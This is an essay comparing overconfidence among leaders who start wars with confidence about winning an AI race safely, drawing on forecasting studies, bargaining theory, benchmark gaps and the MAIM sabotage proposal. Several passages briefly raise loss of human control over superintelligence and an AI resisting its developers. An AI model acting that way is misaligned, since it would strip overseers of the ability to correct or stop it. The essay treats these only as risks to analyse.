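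Nevin (1996) offers some statistical support in *War Initiation and Selection by Consequences*, which examined wars from 1495 to 1990 and found that states started a larger share of their wars after a run of wins and a smaller share after a run of losses. They also went to war again sooner after winning. Overconfidence would produce this pattern, but so would good judgement, since a state that keeps winning may simply be strong. Toft's examples, which include Vietnam and Afghanistan, all went badly. She doesn't count the easy victories that led to another easy victory, so her argument shows how success can mislead but not how often it does.

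AI developers have found and fixed many faults in earlier models, and no AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control. How much these successes should reassure them depends on how closely superintelligence will resemble those models, just as the value of the Venezuelan example depended on how closely Iran resembled Venezuela.

### How leaders come to expect a short war

In *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War*, published in The Strategy Bridge, US Navy officer Ryan Easterday describes a common way of making the mistake. Military planners know that a long war would be ruinous, so they plan for a short one. The plan has to assume that the first attacks will succeed and that the enemy will then accept defeat. In a crisis, political leaders treat the plan as a forecast. Germany's chancellor did this in 1914, when he expected a war of three to four months.

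Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 shows the process. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto designed it to repeat Japan's naval victories over Russia in 1904 and 1905. He thought the chances of winning the war were slim, because the United States would fight on even if the attack succeeded. But he believed it was his duty to keep his doubts to himself and make the plan as good as possible. His bold plan made it easier for the cabinet to choose war.

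Planning for a short war can also make a long one worse. *Over By Christmas*, a paper from the Association of the United States Army, argues that armed forces and their political leaders have underestimated the length and cost of campaigns for a century, largely because they wanted them to be short and cheap. Because they had prepared for quick victories, they were badly equipped for the longer wars they had to fight. Caine's warning about weapons stocks fits this account. By August 2026, American supplies of key weapons had shrunk and the government had turned from air strikes to economic pressure.

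People who plan to win an AI race safely face the same temptation. A ten-year delay for safety work would use up any plausible lead, so their plans include shorter ones. Aschenbrenner's six months and Amodei's extra year or two match the time a leader might have to spare, but neither man bases his figure on an estimate of how long the safety work will take. A government that adopted such a plan could easily mistake the time it has for the time the safety work requires.

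Short-war plans also tend to neglect the opponent's reply. Toft argues that American planners failed to ask what a government would do if it thought its survival was at stake. Vice-President JD Vance did raise this, telling associates that no military expertise could predict how Iran would retaliate if it felt that threatened. Trump later imposed a blockade, expecting Iran to accept his terms quickly. According to the Lowy Institute's *How Trump got Iran wrong*, he was puzzled when it didn't. Both sides sincerely believed they had won. Iran had lost its navy and air force, but its government had survived and discovered how much power the strait gave it.

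This is a problem for anyone who expects rivals to give up once they are clearly behind in AI. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement with China requires Beijing to recognise that it has lost and to trust the winner's promises. Chinese leaders might instead see the American lead as temporary, or as a reason to act before it grows. Americans could misjudge how China would respond even if they were right about every technical question.

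Moore and Healy showed how people can misjudge themselves while reasoning correctly from what little they know, but Lebow thinks war leaders often have the information they need and ignore it. A leader who feels compelled to act needs to believe that the action will work, and avoids looking seriously at the risks because doing so would cause anxiety. More information does little to correct this kind of motivated belief. Lebow finds that such leaders typically plan only for the opening stage and have no "Plan B".

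Netanyahu gave the Americans a reason to feel compelled to act. When they asked about the risks, he acknowledged them but said that the risks of doing nothing were greater and would grow with delay. People who favour racing to superintelligence often argue similarly that somebody else will build it if they don't. They may be right, as Netanyahu may have been. But anyone who accepts such an argument has a strong reason to want the plan to be safe, so they should be more suspicious of a conclusion that it is.

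Advisers also soften or withhold bad news when they speak to leaders. Caine, Trump's chief military adviser, never told him that war with Iran was a terrible idea, though some of Caine's colleagues thought he believed it. He presented options and risks without taking a side, and might follow a warning about one part of the operation with a remark about how many precision bombs were available. Trump seemed to think that the good news cancelled out the bad. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was worried too, but she didn't think it was her place to voice concerns about a military decision in front of others. Trump had also chosen Caine partly for his optimism, because Caine had impressed him years earlier by saying that the United States could defeat the Islamic State much faster than others expected.

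The planning group was small because officials feared leaks. It excluded the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with the largest disruption of oil supplies in history. It also excluded the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, although the Israeli news site Ynetnews reports that she had warned Trump about the strait and the danger of a harder-line government. *Over By Christmas* suggests that small groups encourage people at the edge of the group to censor themselves, because critics risk seeming unpatriotic and losing what influence they have.

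A secret government project to build superintelligence would have similar reasons to involve few people, and AI companies already guard their most advanced work from competitors. The people best placed to see a problem with controlling the AI might then be few, dependent on the project's leaders and reluctant to delay it. More candid advisers would help only if the leaders were willing to listen. Vance told Trump plainly that he thought the war was a bad idea, and Trump went ahead. Lebow also doubts that better procedures can do much about the assumptions leaders bring with them.

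## The case that lost wars do not prove bad judgement

A leader can judge the odds of a war correctly, start it and lose. When Japan's leaders met on 4 February 1904 to decide whether to attack Russia, their chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty if they attacked immediately. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) adds that few of the senior leaders seem to have been highly confident. Japan won, but the estimate would have been no worse if it had lost, because leaders who start ten wars at those odds should expect to lose about five.

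Lindley and Schildkraut treat a failure to win as a sign of misjudgement, but they also call a 50 per cent win rate "indeterminate". In their view, winning two-thirds of the time would imply good calculation and winning one-third would imply bad calculation. By that standard, initiators' overall win rate of 55 per cent is not clear evidence of either, and the case for misjudgement rests on the 23 wars since 1945, of which initiators won about a third.

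How badly that reflects on the leaders' judgement depends on what they expected. One of the two databases behind the figure lists eight wins for initiators, and the other lists seven. If the wars were independent and every initiator had a true 50 per cent chance of outright victory, initiators would win eight or fewer about one time in ten. With a true 70 per cent chance, that would happen about once in 2,000 times. The databases don't record what chances the leaders gave themselves. If they expected a 70 per cent chance, they were almost certainly wrong on average, but an estimate of 50 per cent may well have been right.

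Even odds can be good enough to justify starting a war if the alternative is bad. Before going to war with Russia, Japan had spent 1903 exchanging proposals with it over Korea and Manchuria without winning any real concessions. Lindley and Schildkraut answer that they know of nobody who argues that losing wars have generally become the least bad option for the states that start them. The challenge is reasonable because the sceptics need to explain why the initiators' win rate fell, as well as why it was never very high.

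### Wars that never happened

Datasets of wars leave out the disputes that ended without one. Suppose that 100 leaders are each considering an attack and that each knows the true odds exactly:

| True chance of winning | Disputes | What happens | Wars | Wars won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | The target gives in | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | The two sides fight | 40 | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | The leader holds back | 0 | 0 |

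A historian who counts only wars will find that these leaders lost half of them, although none of the 100 made a mistake. The strongest leaders got what they wanted by threatening war and the weakest sensibly avoided it, so neither group appears in the count. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not a random sample of all cases.

Now suppose the leaders in the even contests had each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning. The historian would still see 40 wars and 20 defeats. A 50 per cent win rate is therefore equally consistent with perfect judgement and with overestimating the chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

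Selection can also hide bad judgement. If a target gives in to a leader who wrongly believes he would win, no war follows, and his mistake never appears in a dataset of wars.

Selection can also make initiators overconfident as a group when leaders in general are not. Imagine five leaders who each have a 50 per cent chance of winning and who estimate it at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Their average estimate is correct. But if only those who estimate 60 per cent or more attack, the two who go to war will put their chances at 65 per cent on average, when the real figure is 50. This is a problem for the sceptics, because an outsider should then discount the confidence of people who have already chosen to fight, even if leaders as a whole have no bias. The same applies to people who have already chosen to race to superintelligence.

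### How rational leaders can end up at war

The table assumes that evenly matched states fight, but it isn't obvious why they should. In Fearon's example, two states bargain over $100. Each has an even chance of winning it all in a war, which would cost each side $20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same is true at other odds. If A's chance of winning is *p*, and the two sides' losses from fighting, as shares of the prize, are *a* for A and *b* for B, both sides prefer peace to war when A gets a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This assumes that the states can divide the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. Since fighting always causes some loss, such a bargain should always exist, and anyone explaining a war has to show why the two sides missed it.

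One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both states are sure of victory, each thinks fighting is worth $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. Telling each other what they know is unlikely to settle the matter, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong, and so neither has much reason to believe the other.

Russia's leaders were almost certain in 1904 that they could beat Japan. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not easily correct them. The Russians would have dismissed claims about the quality of Japanese troops as boasting, and revealing the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it. Russia misjudged the war more seriously than Japan did, but a count of initiators' victories includes Japan's success and omits Russia's error because Russia was the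 target.

Honest warnings can fail for the same reason. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. German leaders knew that Russia would have said something similar even if it did not intend to fight.

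War can also follow when both sides agree about their relative strength. A state may not know how much its opponent is willing to suffer to avoid giving way. A small demand will probably be met, while a larger one gains more if the opponent gives in but carries a greater risk of war. Fearon shows that the best demand usually carries some risk, unless the state would suffer greatly in a war. If war does follow, the state may have taken a risk that was worth taking, even though it turned out badly.

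Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't always trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning today but expects its chance to fall to 20 per cent as its rival grows. With the same prize and costs, fighting now is worth $30. Fighting later would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0, so the rival could eventually leave it with almost nothing. The rival would willingly promise $40 to avoid a war now, but nobody can make the rival pay once it is stronger. Unless the rival can hand over enough immediately, the state does better to attack now, at even odds. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

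A nuclear power watching a rival approach superintelligence could reason in the same way. Aschenbrenner's proposed settlement with China rests on a promise that China would have no means of enforcing. Fearon's argument therefore makes lost wars weaker evidence that people who claim they can win safely are overconfident, but it also strengthens another reason to doubt them, because it shows that a rival could have a rational motive to attack.

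Private information is a weaker excuse for starting a losing war than it first appears. Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrate the problem in *Mutual Optimism and War* with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. Each decides whether to bet that their number is higher, and the bet goes ahead only if both agree. The loser pays the winner, and both also pay a small fee.

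If Alice rolls a 4, she seems more likely to win than to lose. But she knows that Bob will bet only if he has at least a 4 himself, so the best she can hope for is a tie. She should therefore refuse to bet on a 4, and so should Bob. Once both realize this, neither should bet on a 5 either, because the other player will bet only on a 5 or a 6. That leaves only 6s, which would tie and cost both players the fee, so neither player should ever bet.

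A leader who finds that an opponent is also willing to fight should similarly wonder what the opponent knows. Fey and Ramsay prove that if war requires both sides to choose it, and either could settle instead, rational leaders will never fight merely because both are optimistic. If mutual optimism does lead to war under those conditions, at least one leader has reasoned badly. The proof doesn't cover wars that one state can start alone, which may require only the attacker to be optimistic.

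### What leaders said and what datasets record

Leaders who sound confident may not be. Fearon's argument implies that a doubtful state has good reason to exaggerate its strength in public.

Doubts can also disappear inside a government. In 1961 American officers reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and the invasion failed. A historian with only the written advice might unfairly conclude that the Chiefs had been overconfident. But Kennedy had to decide, and the advice left him with too high an estimate.

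Databases also define the initiator differently, and therefore disagree about who started 22 of the 79 wars that Lindley and Schildkraut studied. In nine of the wars, both sides wanted to overturn the existing order, so it is hard to say that either one alone was responsible for choosing to fight.

The databases also differ on how many initiators won, largely because one lists seven ties and the other lists 16 stalemates, compromises and unclear endings. Whether initiators have a poor record depends partly on whether a draw counts as a failure, and some leaders would have been content with a draw.

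Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, may not have needed even a draw. Many scholars believe that he attacked Israel in 1973 knowing that he could not win militarily. He hoped the war would bring enough international pressure to recover the land Egypt had lost in 1967. Lindley and Schildkraut reply that Sadat would still have preferred to win. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that he misjudged his chances. Coding wars by who won on the battlefield can also make leaders' judgement look better than it was, since Lebow found that only about half as many initiators achieved their political goals as won on the battlefield.

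### Testing judgement directly

The simplest way around these problems is to ask people for probabilities and check the answers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, did this between 2015 and 2023 with 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were attending four military education programmes of the kind that officers normally complete to become colonels. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

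The officials made 63,130 assessments, 50,408 of them in numbers. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did not do much better when they used words, as statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

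Friedman also gave each official a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. Somebody who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25, because every gap is 0.5. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent of the officials scored worse than 0.25. They generally gave higher probabilities to the statements that were more likely to be true, but they were far too certain, and this cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge.

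The wording of a question mattered too. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a claim might be true than why it might be false. If leaders do the same, asking "Can we win?" will get them a more encouraging answer than asking "Will we fail?"

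This was a quick survey, and the officials had little reason to work as hard on it as they would on a real decision. It measured their intuitions, with no advisers or intelligence reports to correct them. Only 2,546 of the assessments were forecasts, and the rest concerned existing facts. The officials were even more overconfident about the forecasts, but Friedman warns that those questions may have been harder. Difficulty could also have affected the main result, because Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their performance most on hard tasks. The officials might have done better on questions from their own jobs.

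Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis, and that senior officials often act on intuition anyway. He points to the George W. Bush administration, which invaded Iraq in 2003 after making little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. Its leading members assumed that the US military could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had gone. The survey also suggests that important work does not make people well calibrated. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people recruited online who took one of the same surveys. When the officials gave an answer a 95 per cent chance of being right, it was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 85 per cent for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. But a two-minute warning about overconfidence improved the officials' scores, so at least part of the error seems to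 be a habit that people can correct.

### The cautious Canadians

David Mandel and Alan Barnes found a different pattern when they checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government intelligence analysts who studied the Middle East. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their stated probabilities were close to how often the events happened. Where they erred, they were underconfident, meaning their forecasts were right more often than their wording implied. An underconfident analyst might give each of ten events a 70 per cent chance, and nine of them would happen.

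In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. In the magazine *Policy Options*, the researchers attribute this caution to pressure on analysts to get important forecasts right. The analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most to policymakers, which is the opposite of what we would expect if high stakes made people reckless.

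*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, a critique of how agencies train their analysts, warns that telling everyone to beware of overconfidence could make assessments too hesitant to be useful. A fixed discount on every confident statement would make the Canadians' probabilities less accurate, because they needed to move further from 50 per cent.

Friedman mentions two smaller American studies with more mixed results. In one, 199 official judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, which covered 99 forecasts, intelligence analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Most intelligence organisations don't track their own accuracy (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*), so it is hard to know which pattern is typical.

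The Canadian forecasts and Friedman's survey don't really contradict each other, because the Canadians wrote considered reports about a region they knew, while Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects. It is harder to say which group a president or chief executive resembles. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) argues that people learn to judge well when they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters do this with rain but have more trouble with hurricanes, which are rarer, and leaders make decisions about war even less often than forecasters predict hurricanes.

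A leader can also overrule careful analysts. In February 2026, American analysts told Trump that the hoped-for change of government in Iran was detached from reality, but he did not accept their judgement.

### From confidence to attack

Neither the survey nor the Canadian forecasts show that overconfident people are more likely to start wars. Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). Volunteers played the leaders of rival countries in a simulated conflict and could attack each other. Beforehand, they predicted their rank among 200 players. An unbiased group would have guessed about 100 on average, but the players expected to do better than that. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

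Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone tended to expect more success, but this pattern did not hold within either sex, so the experiment could not distinguish the hormone's influence from other differences between men and women.

In Moore and Healy's terms, the players showed overplacement (they ranked themselves too high relative to others), and Friedman's officials showed overprecision (they were too certain). The experiment is useful because it connects a player's confidence before the game with the decision to attack, which counts of real wars cannot do. But its players risked no lives, and the link could have other causes, such as aggressive people also tending to be confident.

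Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, built a computer model of competing states and found that overconfidence could give a state an advantage. This may be because, as biologists had already suggested, a bold competitor takes risky opportunities that a cautious one would pass up, and the gains can outweigh the occasional failures. This is a defence of overconfident leaders but not of their estimates, which would still be too high. The defence also depends on the state surviving its failures, and a state that loses control of superintelligence may not get another attempt.

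The evidence of bias in individual judgement is stronger than the evidence from win rates alone, because Friedman could compare what people believed with what was true, while win rates record only outcomes. His results are a good reason to distrust a leader's unexamined estimate of 90 per cent, but a weaker reason to distrust an analyst who has written down hundreds of forecasts and had them checked.

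## How an AI race differs from a war

Leaders' mistakes about war are a good guide to their judgement about AI only if both contests are hard to predict for the same reasons. Some of the reasons war is hard to predict don't apply to an AI race. Each difference affects the discount, which is how far an outsider should lower the odds that a leader gives. The same difference can reduce the discount on one part of the claim to win safely and increase it on another, because evidence about who will be first may not help predict who can keep control.

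### Obstacles that do not fight back

A military plan has to work against people who are trying to make it fail. The most damaging American misjudgement about Iran in 2026 was about how Iran would respond, and Iran had every reason to choose the response that would hurt most.

A military enemy adapts to defeat its opponent's plans, but the technical obstacles to building AI, such as shortages of chips, electricity and good ideas, do not. Leaders should therefore be able to forecast technical progress more reliably than a military campaign, which argues for a smaller discount. This applies only to the engineering, because whether a lead is decisive and whether rivals hold back depend on how other people respond, and a sufficiently capable AI might resist its own developers.

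Developers can also test their work before committing to the next step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring competing AI models, and new scores come out every few weeks. Generals have exercises and war games, but they can find out how good their army is against a particular enemy only by fighting it. If McDermott is right that people learn to judge well by predicting often and quickly seeing the results, AI developers have an advantage over war leaders.

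That advantage is greatest for judging who is ahead. No benchmark measures whether a lead would let one country impose its will on another, and good results from today's models are weak evidence about far more capable successors. Companies have also allowed less time for testing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, notes in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that outside testing before a release typically lasted days or weeks. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He thinks the change is due partly to better safety procedures and otherwise to competition.

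### Many small decisions

A war usually starts with an order. When Trump ordered the attack on Iran, he had the whole proposal to consider, even if he judged it badly. An AI company usually makes smaller decisions, such as buying more chips, training a somewhat better model or handing its AI systems a little more of the research.

Small steps make it easier to change course. When Anthropic delayed training its next model in 2026, it did not have to negotiate a ceasefire first. But small steps also let people avoid estimating the total risk. Suppose a company takes 20 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster. Every decision looks 99 per cent safe, yet the chance that all 20 go well is

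0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so the company has accepted an 18 per cent risk of disaster without ever deciding to.

In an AI race, the closest equivalent to an order to attack may be the start of an "intelligence recursion", which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. A company could treat this as a formal decision and ask for an estimate of the risks first. But if it automates its research gradually, it may reach the same point without anyone deciding to. The absence of a single decision therefore makes confidence more reliable only if developers regularly stop and reassess the whole project.

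### Several competitors at once

War leaders usually have one main enemy to assess. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one between the two superpowers and one among about five companies (perhaps only two, at most a dozen). The head of an American AI company has to beat American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

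An outsider can partly check such people's confidence before the race is over, because the competitors' chances of being first can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If two competitors each put their chance at 50 per cent, both may be right, but if three do, their estimates add up to 150 per cent and are too high by at least about 17 percentage points on average.

A country with several strong companies is in a better position than any one of them, because it doesn't matter to the country which one succeeds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. There is therefore much less reason to doubt that America is ahead than to doubt any one company's claim that it will win.

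More competitors also make it more likely that one will be careless. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is about 41 per cent. Competition can also make careful developers less cautious. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did.

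### How large the leads are and how long they last

Military planners can at least count an enemy's tanks and ships. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore enter a confrontation, each believing it was more likely to win.

Published measurements put China several months behind. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the lag at 93 days on 3 December for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and at 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

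Even a careful measurement goes out of date quickly. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026) summarised a Stanford University report as finding that the gap between US and Chinese models had "largely closed". When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, it scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, Kimi was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the same firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A president might have thought the race was nearly level after a briefing in October and felt comfortably ahead after one in December.

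The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examined 35 benchmark results that Moonshot itself had published for an earlier model, Kimi K3. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Comparisons over several years are harder still, because developers design each benchmark for the models of its time (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). All these figures also leave out unreleased models.

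At Aschenbrenner's rate of ten years of military progress for each year of lead, a 93-day lead would equal about two and a half years of military progress, and a seven-month lead about six years. Both are far short of the 20 to 30 years he credits to the American-led coalition in the Gulf War.

An AI company can also lose its lead if rivals steal or copy its work. Brundage cites RAND experts who found that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably defending themselves against skilled state hackers. Rivals can copy more openly by distillation, training one model on another's answers. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it. According to the commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot denies this and credits the jump in Kimi K3's performance to its own changes in the model's design. He adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro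 improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. This is some evidence that Moonshot can advance without distillation, but the company may have used answers collected earlier.

These short leads should lower confidence that being first will be decisive. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone close together. They think uncertainty about how large and lasting a lead is will discourage leaders from dramatic moves. That reaction would be sensible, but it requires leaders to recognize how uncertain they are, and overprecision is the failure to recognize this.

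However, a small lead might grow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree with proponents of the dominance doctrine that automated AI research could widen such a lead dramatically. If they are right, the present gap is a poor guide to the final one, and both a confident leader and a sceptic who relies on today's benchmarks could be badly wrong.

### No finish line and no second attempt

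Wars often end with a surrender or a treaty, but no agreed event would mark the end of an AI race. An article mentioned in the RAND collection identifies five separate AI races between the United States and China. A leader who never says which race counts can claim victory in whichever is going well, and so avoid learning that an earlier forecast was wrong.

Because an AI race has no finish line, it is also easy to overlook how much winning would have to achieve. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes the claim that AI could in principle give a country a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that the United States could achieve this soon enough to justify the effort. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in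 the Bay of Bengal whose people use stone-age tools and have violently rejected contact with outsiders. He partly concedes that the island is a weak example, because industrial countries have little to gain there and nobody has tried very hard. The wars are better evidence that a much more powerful country can still lack a decisive advantage.

Wars kill many people who had no say in starting them, but an initiator's own soldiers and taxpayers usually bear a large share of the burden. A loss of control over superintelligence could kill people in every country, including those that never joined the race, which raises the question of whose acceptance of the risk should count. An article from the Lowy Institute goes too far in arguing that states will disregard this danger because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. Leaders who cause a global catastrophe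 are likely to die in it, so they have some reason to take the danger seriously. But they have less reason to check their estimate of the risk carefully when most of the people in danger can't vote them out, sue them or fight back.

A state that is losing a war can usually ask for terms. After a loss of control over AI, there might be nobody willing to negotiate and no later chance to apply the lesson. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers would have only one chance to keep control, because they could not repeatedly test the later stages of the process. A long run of smaller, earlier successes could mislead them. Rendall and colleagues compare this with nuclear weapons, where decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

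High stakes don't necessarily make an estimate worse, as the cautious Canadian analysts showed. But unlike war leaders, the developers of a superintelligence would have no earlier failures at the same task to learn from, so their estimates of whether they can keep control should be discounted more than military forecasts.

### How rivals can turn the race back into a war

An AI race has no battlefield enemy unless rivals interfere with one another's projects, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they will. Like Aschenbrenner, they expect sole possession of superintelligence to bring overwhelming military power, perhaps even over nuclear states. Rivals could not enforce a promise to use it peacefully, so they would want to stop the project before it succeeded.

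At present, rivals could probably stop a state from gaining an AI monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security. So few firms supply advanced chips that a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres with missiles. If every state expects this response, none should try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

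Parts of this have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. But the Allies were already fighting Germany, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. That war had other aims too, but it is a reason not to assume that attacks on a weapons programme will stay limited.

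Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that MAIM's threat would deter anyone, because a state would lose the same thing by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful, because a determined state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might avoid the most provocative methods. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to delay a race, but it doesn't rule out a state going ahead despite the threats.

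Timing is a harder problem. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can monitor its progress and stop it in time, and he thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals time to act. But when Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that a lead of a few months could become decisive, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could leave rivals far behind. These two answers are hard to reconcile. If a recursion took two years, a rival three months behind could start its own long before the leader finished. A two-week recursion might make the lead decisive, but rivals would have no time to respond. Deterrence by sabotage works best at speeds in between, and nobody yet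 knows how fast a recursion would be.

Other critics object that MAIM has no clear red line, an announced threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as the threshold, but add that a vague threat can also work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested that limit. However, a rival would gain much less from attacking the grid than from superintelligence, so it has less reason to test the limit.

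Protecting AI projects could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), two of Rendall's co-authors, suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that better surveillance and computer security may one day defeat covert sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, and rivals would have no mild way to signal alarm. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and therefore encourages miscalculation.

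Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply is that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This may be a good defence of their policy, but it weakens any claim to be able to win safely. Rivals will stop an attempt to win if MAIM works, and the attempt may start a war if MAIM fails because threats escalate. An attempt would succeed peacefully only if rivals failed to notice it in time, could not stop it or chose to let it go ahead.

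Rivals might ignore an AI project, attack it, or wait and copy it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They say a government might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Mueller suggests in the RAND collection that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, which would make attacking them counterproductive.

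### Mistaken beliefs and open progress

Mueller's main point is that leaders' beliefs about AI can cause a war whether or not they are true. Chinese leaders who believed that an American breakthrough was about to disarm them might attack, even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive very advanced AI. Mueller compares their possible position with Japan's in 1941, when desperation led it into a disastrous war. A threat to destroy China's data centres in retaliation might not deter them, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's stronger one.

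Confident talk about winning can therefore make winning harder. When an American president says that whoever wins AI wins, he gives Beijing a reason to prevent an American victory. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AI will do for its military. He doubts that the US government could control the message, because companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

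He argues that deterrence usually works and that everyone can see the damage a major war between great powers would do, so he isn't predicting one. He worries more about small, deniable attacks that escalate. But he observes that major wars often begin when clever leaders with fairly good information make poor decisions, and he doesn't expect AI to prevent this.

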